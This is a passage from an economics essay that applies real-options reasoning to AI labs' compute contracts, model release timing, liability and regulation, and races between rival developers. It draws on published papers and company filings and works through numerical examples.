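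Scarcity can also change g. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Supply was growing too, as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But when buyers compete for every chip, better chips may not make computing cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computing rose by 10 percent a year, g would be −0.10 and r + g would be −0.05. The lab should then buy now even if the chips would sit unused for a while, provided they didn't wear out or become obsolete in the meantime.

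Lead times add to the delay when a lab waits to buy compute. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). With that lead time, a lab that waits a year to see how demand develops gets its chips at least two years from now.

Such long lead times also make it hard to order the right amount. Anthropic's quarterly compute expense rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If its needs kept growing at that pace, an order placed today would have to cover four times today's needs if delivered in 12 months, or eight times if delivered in 18. Suppose the lab orders eight times today's needs and growth turns out to be threefold a year, which is Epoch's figure for OpenAI's compute spending. It will need only 5.2 times as much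 as today, so about a third of the capacity will be idle. If growth is fivefold instead, the lab will lack more than a quarter of the compute it needs.

Anthropic has already made the second mistake: it acknowledges having underestimated its compute needs in the past, and says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. In *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, Ojha describes a lab with a reputation for being too cautious about compute that then arranged to get it from Google, Amazon and SpaceX within weeks. A buyer in that position has little bargaining power, a disadvantage of waiting that the simple rule leaves out.

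### What compute contracts commit

Labs mostly rent their compute. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. A lab that must pay rent for ten years whatever happens has given up the option to wait, just as a buyer has, so how much flexibility a lab keeps by renting depends on the terms of the lease.

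Few labs publish those terms. Anthropic disclosed many of its own in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and in later amendments. SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic, had disclosed their agreement in its own filing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

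| Supplier | Ends | Anthropic pays | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX (May agreement) | May 2029 | $1.25 billion a month | On 90 days' notice |

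The first three are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. The lab exercises its option when it signs such a contract. Microsoft's extra clause protects Anthropic if the data centres are late, but not if Anthropic loses customers.

The SpaceX agreement is different because Anthropic can end it early. The agreement is worth nearly $45 billion in total, but once Anthropic gives notice it owes at most three months' fees, or $3.75 billion at full price. However, SpaceX has the same right, and it builds competing AI models. Anthropic would want to leave if computing became cheap, while SpaceX would want to leave if computing became so scarce that it could charge another customer more or needed the chips itself, which is also when Anthropic would find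 the capacity hardest to replace. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Under a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, the lab leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated data centres. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", accelerators being AI chips. This is an option in the textbook sense, because the lab pays for the building and its power supply to keep the right to install chips later. Anthropic can run its models on four families of chips, so it can also put off choosing among them. The strategy fits the rule for falling prices well, since the lab commits early to data centre capacity, which is scarce, and waits to commit to chips because they keep improving.

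The option isn't cheap, however. Some of the power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with take-or-pay terms and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. These terms only loosely limit how much the lab could lose.

The chip leases last five years, and the rent totals $125.2 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If price-performance keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, a dollar will buy about 4.5 times as much computing power at the end of the lease as at the start. A tenant with a fixed rent bears the chips' resulting loss of value during the lease, and the owner bears any further loss afterwards. A lease also has the advantage that it expires. Microsoft recently declined to renew a contract for computing capacity with Oracle and has been turning off the rented machines, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down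 Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

Suppliers carry part of the risk too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, guarantees $29 billion. The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper by protecting the lenders if Anthropic stops paying, but it doesn't release Anthropic from the lease. Suppliers also limit how much risk they accept. Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut its initial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

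### What happens if revenue arrives late

By November 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Other published totals are lower, partly because they are earlier and partly because they count different contracts. About $71 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could get through a year even if it didn't grow.

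Several such years would be harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of these obligations by the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year, more than one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue, before salaries and other costs. Revenue grew by 47 percent in that quarter, and another quarter of such growth would nearly bring it up to the yearly obligations. But if the growth came two years late, the lab would still owe the money in the meantime.

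Meanwhile, Anthropic's customers have kept their own option to leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) points out that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. It has been offering businesses lower prices in return for fixed minimum spending over several years, in effect paying them to give up their option to leave.

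A lab also risks having the wrong kind of capacity. Anthropic warns that its leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change. A single pool of compute protects a lab when demand moves from training to serving customers, but not when total demand falls or the chips are the wrong kind.

Less is public about OpenAI's contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) puts the face value of OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, the most of any buyer it lists, and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Both totals include optional maximums. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of its total is a firm commitment.

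OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A company can revise a target freely, but it needs the supplier's consent to revise a take-or-pay contract. When a forecast can change by more than 40 percent in five months, a lab has a good reason to wait before contracting for all the compute it expects to need.

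### A firm order or a right to expand

Suppose that a lab must order computing capacity 18 months ahead. Customers will turn out to need either $20 billion or $10 billion worth of it, with equal chances. Each $1 billion of capacity in use earns $1.6 billion, and idle capacity earns nothing. The lab can order the full $20 billion or only $10 billion. It can also order $10 billion and pay a fee of $1 billion for the right to add the other half for $11 billion once it knows what customers need. The profits, in billions of dollars and ignoring interest, are:

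| Order | High demand | Low demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, firm | 12 | −4 | 4 |
| $10 billion, firm | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $10 billion with a right to expand | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The right to expand is the best choice here. Compared with the full order, it costs the lab $2 billion if demand is high and saves $9 billion if demand is low. Its advantage therefore comes from the low-demand case, as Bernanke's principle would suggest. The supplier would have to cut the price of the full order from $20 billion to $16.5 billion to make it equally attractive.

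The best choice depends on how likely the lab thinks high demand is. If the chance is above about 82 percent, the full order is best. If it is below 20 percent, the right isn't worth its fee, and the lab should order $10 billion without it.

All this assumes that the supplier delivers the extra capacity at the agreed price. Demand is likely to be high for every lab at the same time, and that is when a supplier will be most tempted to back out. Suppose the chance of high demand is 75 percent. If delivery is certain, the right to expand is worth 8.75 on average and the full order is worth 8. If the chance of getting the extra capacity when it is needed falls below 80 percent, the full order is better.

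A right to expand at the market price would be worth even less. Suppose the extra capacity in the original example, with equal chances of high and low demand, costs $15 billion when demand is high. Using the right then gains only $1 billion, and only half the time, which doesn't cover the fee.

AIStockWire counts about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute contracts by value as non-cancellable. This is a reasonable choice for a lab that is very confident of growth or doubts that suppliers would hold capacity for it at a fixed price. Anthropic's history of running short of compute gives it grounds for both beliefs, though a lab that has just been surprised by high demand may also be too quick to expect more of it.

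## When to release a model that might do irreversible harm

A compute contract that turns out badly costs the lab and its backers money, but a bad release can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Suppose for now that a single decision-maker chooses when to release a model and that no rival can release one first.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Step risk is the danger that comes with each advance to a more capable AI system, however quickly that advance happens. State risk is the danger that builds up the longer we stay at a given level of AI capability. Releasing a powerful model carries step risk. While the lab holds the model back, people face state risk from dangers the model might have reduced, such as disease or attacks that use weaker AI systems. Waiting two years carries about twice the state risk of waiting one. Waiting lowers step risk only if researchers use the time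 to make the system safer.

Let p be the probability that a release fails, and suppose that safety work makes it fall at a steady rate k from its starting value p₀. Let h be the yearly cost of waiting as a share of what a successful release is worth. It combines the hazard rate of losing the opportunity and the benefit people go without. If a successful release is worth 1, a release after t years is worth

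e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

A short further delay gains kp, because the release becomes less likely to fail, and costs h(1 − p). The lab should wait as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

p = h/(h + k)

This resembles the rule for a falling price, but here the chance of failure falls instead. Suppose the failure risk starts at 20 percent and decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, and waiting reduces the value of a successful release by 5 percent a year. The lab should release when the risk reaches 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, which takes about 1.6 years. The release is then worth 0.84 in today's terms, compared with 0.80 for releasing at once.

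If waiting cost 15 percent a year, the acceptable risk would be 23 percent and the lab should release immediately. It should also release immediately if waiting cost 5 percent a year but safety work reduced the risk at a rate below 0.2 a year, because delay would then add too little safety.

In the rule so far, a failure loses only what a success would have gained. If a failure also does harm worth H times the value of a success, the acceptable risk is divided by 1 + H. With H = 3, the acceptable risk falls from 9 percent to 2.3 percent, and the best wait grows from 1.6 years to more than four.

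*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder with the same structure. In Binder's model, the drawback of waiting is that humanity might not survive until the launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of that background hazard. In the notation above, the chance of success, 1 − p, is then growing by a fraction h a year.

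### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Bostrom applies the trade-off to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts ordinary deaths in the meantime as the harm of waiting. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He assumes that a successful launch would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

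When delay is possible, the acceptable risk is much lower. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best time to launch is when p equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). That is almost the rule above with h at 2.5 percent. Bostrom calculates these best delays:

| Yearly fall in failure risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
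| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety progress is fairly slow.

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until a superintelligent system exists, but then they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, and 10 percent or less after that. With a starting risk of 20 percent and the 5 percent loss from waiting used earlier, a lab should pause for only those 3.6 months. The risk would then be about 14 percent, and further progress would be too slow to justify a longer pause.

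If safety work achieves little before the system is ready, getting there sooner adds little risk. In one scenario, the system would be ready in five years, and the initial risk of 20 percent would fall by only 5 percent a year until then. The best plan is then to reach the capability five years earlier and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which the paper gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also requires that the lab can hold the finished system safely during the pause.

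Testing lets a lab decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because the lab launches systems that pass their tests sooner. People do better on average in both cases, provided that decision-makers act on the results. Adner and Levinthal's work on firms that cannot abandon projects suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

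### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's calculation is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves future generations for later work, and this choice affects the answer more than any other input. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the relevant drawback of waiting is the yearly chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent and safety work cuts the failure risk by 10 percent a year. The acceptable failure risk is then just under 1 percent, and if the risk starts at 20 percent, the wait is about 29 years instead of eight months.

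The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only living people and counts their well-being instead of their preferences. Haggstrom expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks it is a reasonable minimum that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

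In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, so even a calculation limited to existing people should include those wishes. Another commenter says the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, may be one component of a more plausible and complex view. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

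According to a footnote in the paper, the failure risk can be read as the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, the launch-or-never calculation favors a launch that kills 97 percent of humanity and lets the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years, because the average life would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximize. The stopping rule is still usable despite these objections, because anyone can put a different loss from waiting or a larger loss from failure into it. But it cannot determine whether the people at risk have agreed to the launch.

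### Learning from time and learning from use

In these models, safety improves on a known schedule. Often, though, nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, and the reason to wait is to find out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, even if nobody uses the technology, so waiting is enough to learn about the risk.

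Let q be the new technology's output relative to the old one's in a given sector, and let m be the damage it would do there after a disaster, as a multiple of its output. The current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind is μ. If it is, the disaster arrives at a hazard rate of λ, and a sector that uses the technology cannot switch back with probability η. With a discount rate r and yearly growth rates g₀ for the old technology and g₁ for the new, a sector should adopt when

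q − 1 > μλη × [1/(r − g₀) + (m − 1)q/(r − g₁)]

The left side is the extra output today. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the lasting damage. The sectors where the technology would do the least harm should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the formula, even the least harmful sector should wait about 18 years. If the growth advantage is 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this example, adoption should be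 slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage, while a short delay gives up little of a long and prosperous future.

The decades in these results come largely from the assumption that a disaster typically takes 20 years to appear. After 20 quiet years, μ has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If a disaster typically appeared within one year, a single quiet year would lower μ by the same amount.

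Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Gans's model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, so they learn nothing about it by waiting. The chance of discovering the harm equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology.

In the earlier release example, a safe model earns 100 and an unsafe one loses 300. Now suppose the model can run for two periods, with second-period amounts worth 10 percent less. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, releasing it for one period has an expected value of −20. But the lab learns from full use whether the model is safe, and a safe one will earn another 100 in the second period. If the lab can then withdraw an unsafe model, releasing at once is worth −20 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 43.

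In general, let b be the benefit per period, d the damage from an unsafe model before subtracting that benefit, and v the discount factor. Release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

(1 + v)b/(d + vb)

With b = 100, d = 400 and v = 0.9, that is about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent for a single period.

If use is irreversible, a partial release can be best. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the best plan in Gans's model is to release to about 69 percent of users and extend to the rest if no harm appears. This plan has an expected value of 43, compared with 38 for a full release. At 26 percent, a full release would have a negative expected value, but releasing to 47 percent of users would still have an expected value of 12. These shares are large because discovery of harm in Gans's model is proportional to use. A much smaller first stage would be enough to reveal a common fault,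 which would show up among the first few thousand users, but a rare fault might not appear until millions of people had used the AI model.

Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. A lab can test in private whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it can learn little that way about how years of use affect schoolchildren. Learning from use helps little when the first failure could leave no chance to apply the lesson.

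### Models that can be withdrawn and models that cannot

Being able to withdraw a model matters a great deal in these examples, so the best release date can differ between a model that the lab hosts and can shut down and one whose weights it publishes.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, begin with a single firm that can release its model now or test it privately for one period first. Let p be the chance that the model is unsafe, B the profit per period from a safe model, L the firm's loss from an unsafe one, and β the share of unsafe models that testing catches. If both choices are profitable and the firm can withdraw the model, releasing now is worth more than testing by

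(1 − p)B − pL + vp(1 − β)L

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the value of what public use reveals and testing would miss. If the firm cannot withdraw the model, that information is useless, as Choi and colleagues note, and the last term becomes −vpβL. The firm now forgoes whatever the tests would have taught it. With the same figures as before:

| Chance the model is unsafe | Release now, hosted | Release now, weights published | Test first, half of unsafe models caught | Test first, all caught |
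|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92 | 38 | 45 | 72 |
| 30% | 43 | −38 | 22.5 | 63 |

If the chance of harm is 20 percent, the lab should release a hosted model now, even if a perfect test is available. But it should hold back the model's weights for testing, even if the test would catch only half of dangerous models. The earlier version of this example favoured waiting because it assumed a single, final release. In this version, a hosted model earns money while the lab learns whether it is harmful, and the lab can limit the harm to that period.

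Withdrawing a hosted model may not work. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Suppose the lab might be unable to stop the harm in the second period. At 20 percent risk, releasing a hosted model now is then better than running a perfect test first only if withdrawal works at least 63 percent of the time.

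This analysis assumes that the damage from one period is bearable. If an unsafe model could do catastrophic damage within days, L is very large however the lab releases it, so hosting offers little protection.

### When a lab's best date is also society's

A lab doesn't receive all the benefits of a release or pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues show exactly when the two omissions cancel out. Their single firm chooses the socially best timing only if

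unpaid harm / liability = consumer benefit / profit

Liability here means the part of the harm that the firm has to pay for. Suppose that a safe model earns the lab 100 per period and gives its users benefits worth 200 beyond what they pay, while an unsafe one does harm of 900. The ratio on the right is 2, so liability should be 300, which leaves 600 unpaid. If testing catches 80 percent of unsafe models and the lab can withdraw the model, the lab's choices are:

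| Liability | Releases at once if the risk is below | Tests first if the risk is between | Never releases if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55% and 83% | 83% |
| 300 | 29% | 29% and 63% | 63% |
| 900 | 12% | 12% and 36% | 36% |

The middle row is also best for society. If a lab is liable for only 100, it releases the model too soon. If it is liable for all the harm, it waits too long, because it receives only a third of the benefit of success. The case for making labs pay for all the harm therefore holds only if they also receive most of the benefit.

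Better tests can also change when a lab releases a model. But with these discount rates, a test that catches fewer than about 47 percent of unsafe models makes no difference, because the lab will either release at once or not at all.

Liability of this kind works only up to the amount the lab can pay. If an unsafe model could do damage many times the lab's worth, bankruptcy caps L and the lab will release too early, however much liability the law imposes. Competition can also move the release date away from the social optimum, even when the two ratios match.

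### Why a charge for harm may not be enough

Suppose a regulator sets liability at the right level, but it puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 30 percent and the lab puts it at 5 percent. In a single period, a lab that earns 100 from a safe model and pays 300 for an unsafe one expects to gain 80, so it releases the model. Only a liability above 1,900 would stop it. If the lab's estimate were 1 percent, the liability would have to exceed 9,900, which would also deter more careful labs from releasing models with a 2 percent risk. The regulator cannot observe what the lab believes, so it does not know what liability to set.

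Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), as described by Choi and colleagues, show that for this reason a standard Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it imposes on others, does not produce the best outcome. They propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first sets rules for how a developer may experiment with the model, through limited trials and attempts by testers to make it misbehave, and then separately regulates its public release. The release decision can then depend on evidence from the experiments. This should matter most when the lab and the regulator disagree at first, since both can use the test results to revise their estimates.

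Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, identify another weakness of taxes. In their model, a developer learns privately as it expands a technology, and the regulator doesn't know how much it will learn, or how soon. They look for the policy that gives society the best outcome in the worst case. A tax that rises steadily with the technology's scale does badly in that case, because each step that passes without a disaster makes the developer just optimistic enough to pay for the next, although society would want it to stop, and the losses can grow without limit. A fixed entry fee with a hard limit on scale avoids this. The developer pays nothing more to expand below the limit, so it can respond fully to bad news, but it has to stop at the limit however optimistic it is.

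### A limit on the speed of scaling

A fixed limit makes little sense if the regulator is learning too. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a lab that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up reveals some dangers (learning by doing), and others appear only with time (learning by waiting). The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the lab may scale in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given only what it knows.

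No policy can guarantee more than this, because the lab may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than that. In the model, the lab knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, because it bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains.

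Suppose a safe model is worth 100 each to the lab and to society, and an unsafe one costs society 300 but the lab only 100. Society would want to stop when the chance of harm exceeds 25 percent, and the lab when it exceeds 50 percent. If the lab's private tests show a 60 percent chance of harm, it will stop below the cap, and society benefits from the lab's knowledge. If they show a 40 percent chance, the lab will want to go further than it should, but it can't exceed the cap, which is the scale the regulator would have chosen anyway. So the lab departs from the regulator's plan only by going slower, and only when society would also want it to.

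A speed limit also preserves the option to stop. A model used in a few thousand workplaces this year can stay at that scale next year if bad news arrives. Waiting may also give researchers time to fix problems, which Koh and Sanguanmoo expect to be harder once a technology is widely used. Adding this effect to their theoretical model does not change their result.

The speed limit is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and remains one the regulator will want to follow later. Under the alternatives, the regulator would at some point do better by changing the rules, and a lab that foresaw this could adjust its behaviour to influence the change. A lab's board that knows less than its product team has a similar problem, and could set the same kind of limit by approving each expansion separately.

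The guarantee applies only to labs that are too eager to release. A lab that faces the full 900 of liability in the earlier example may hold back a model that society would want, and a cap won't make it release sooner. A policy chosen for its worst case can also do badly in ordinary cases. If a model is safe and the lab has good private evidence for that, the cap still delays its release until the regulator has learned enough to raise the cap. The harm from this delay depends heavily on how quickly the regulator learns.

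## How rivals change the value of waiting

In the release example from the start, the lab expected 20 from releasing its model at once and 72 from testing it for another period. Both figures leave out the chance that a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. If that happens with probability x, and the lab earns nothing when it does, waiting is worth 72(1 − x), which is more than 20 as long as x is below about 72 percent. The threat of a rival makes the option to wait less valuable, but waiting can still be the better choice even when a rival will probably release first.

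The limit is much lower if the rival's model can also hurt the lab. Suppose it is as likely to be unsafe as the lab's own, and would cost the lab the same 300. If the rival releases first, the lab then expects to lose 60. Waiting is worth 72(1 − x) − 60x, and it beats immediate release only if x is below about 39 percent. (This assumes that the rival stays out of the market if the lab releases first.)

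Economists call it preemption when a firm acts early because a rival might act first. McDonald and Siegel's model already allows for an opportunity that may suddenly disappear, but it treats the chance of that happening in any period as fixed. For an AI lab deciding whether to release a model, that chance depends on the rival, which is making the same calculation about the lab. Both labs wait if each thinks the other has a 20 percent chance of releasing, but both release if each puts the chance at 80 percent, even though their models haven't changed.

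### When competition makes firms wait longer

Rivalry can lengthen the wait as well as shorten it. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) studies two firms that can each start a research project, where only the first to succeed gets a patent. Both the success of the research and the value of the patent are uncertain. In some cases, the threat of preemption reduces the value of waiting, and one firm starts early and the other follows later. In other cases, both firms wait longer than they would if they cooperated, because each fears starting a patent race. Weeds's 1999 draft adds that they also wait longer than a single firm with no rival.

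This can happen because starting research only gives a firm a chance of winning the patent in each later month. If the rival would respond by starting too, the first firm leads only briefly before it has to compete, and it has paid its costs earlier than it wanted to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) states that firms delay in this way when the patent's value is volatile enough and the technology risky enough. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

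The comparison suits a lab deciding whether to begin an expensive research programme. It suits the release of a finished model less well, because a lab that releases first starts winning customers immediately.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

It seems natural that rivals would hold back if a mistake could be disastrous for all of them. Tan argues that they would not. The model has two developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each developer. The leader deploys first, and the follower gets a share S of the value if the system is safe. Their expected payoffs are:

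- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, because a disaster hurts both developers whoever causes it. When a developer compares leading with following, the term cancels. Leading is better if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

and D does not appear. Whether deployment is worthwhile in itself is a separate matter. The leader expects a gain only if

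V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The thresholds for V are then:

| Cost of catastrophe to each developer | Racing starts at | Leader expects a gain above | Both together expect a gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The last column is higher because it counts the harm to both developers, though not to anyone else. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". For example, if AGI is worth 20 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so a developer that thinks its rival is about to deploy will deploy first.

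The release example has the same property. If a lab is certain to lose the race by waiting, its expected payoff is 20 if it releases now and −60 if it waits, a difference of 80. If an unsafe model caused a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the payoffs would be −520 and −600, and the difference would still be 80.

A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it puts the chance of safety at 80 percent for its own system and 75 percent for the rival's. With a catastrophe cost of 100, it starts racing when AGI is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. In this case, a higher catastrophe cost strengthens the incentive to race, and at 200 or more the developer should try to deploy first however little AGI is worth. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race either, unless it led governments to change what the developers stand to gain or lose.

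### Will the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's conclusion depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one developer holds back, the other goes ahead. Let y be the chance that this happens, and suppose that neither developer gains or loses anything if it doesn't. With no follower share, deploying is then better than holding back if

V > [I + (1 − y)(1 − π)D]/π

If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the threshold is 12.5 when the rival is certain to deploy, 37.5 when the chance is 90 percent and 137.5 when it is 50 percent. So the threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe unless the developer is certain that its rival will deploy, and a 10 percent doubt is enough to triple it.

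The model also leaves out most of what makes waiting valuable. Tan assumes that V follows geometric Brownian motion, as in the standard theory of real options, but neither threshold includes V's volatility. Tan acknowledges this and leaves pricing the option to wait to later work. The thresholds come from comparing leading with following at a single moment, so they leave out the value of what another month of safety research might achieve.

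*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. As Tan summarises it, two developers each choose whether to cooperate on safe development, and restraint by both is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the study describes the choice before a race begins, while the newer model describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

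The two results are closer than they look. With Tan's payoffs, an AGI worth 20 and a catastrophe cost of 100, a developer expects:

| Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival is about to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −20 |
| Deploy | −14 | −14 |

Throughout the suicide region, each developer does best to race if its rival races and to hold back if its rival holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and a more harmful catastrophe widens the range in which restraint is stable. Which outcome occurs depends on what the developers believe about each other.

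Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system. It must be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each developer, or 200 when that cost is 100, to raise the racing threshold to the level in the last column of the earlier table. Because nobody may be left to sue after a catastrophe, Tan would have developers post the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. In the formula, however, the developer pays only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens a fifth of the time. A deposit that an uncertified developer is sure to lose could therefore be a fifth as large, or 40. Tan accepts that no developer could post the full sum for a worldwide catastrophe, and even a fifth of it would be far too much. But a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

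The other proposal is to promise the follower part of the prize. A share of 40 percent raises the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for both developers when a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. If the loss is 1,000, a share of about 49 percent is enough. So unlike the liability, the share barely has to rise as the loss grows. But the promise works only if the follower trusts the winner to keep it, which is a lot to ask when the winner may by then be far more powerful.

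### Two labs that can learn from each other

Choi and colleagues add a second lab to their model of release and testing. If both labs release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one lab releases first and its AI model proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other releases. The two AI models may also share flaws, since labs build them in similar ways.

Take the earlier case in which a safe model earns 100 per period, an unsafe one loses 300, the chance of harm is 30 percent and later amounts count for 10 percent less. Suppose that private tests catch every unsafe model. Releasing now has an expected loss of 20 in the first period and teaches the labs nothing that tests would not, so they do best together if both wait. But each is tempted by the larger share it would keep if both models proved safe. With a first mover's share of k, that temptation is worth

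0.9 × (chance that both are safe) × (k − ½) × 100

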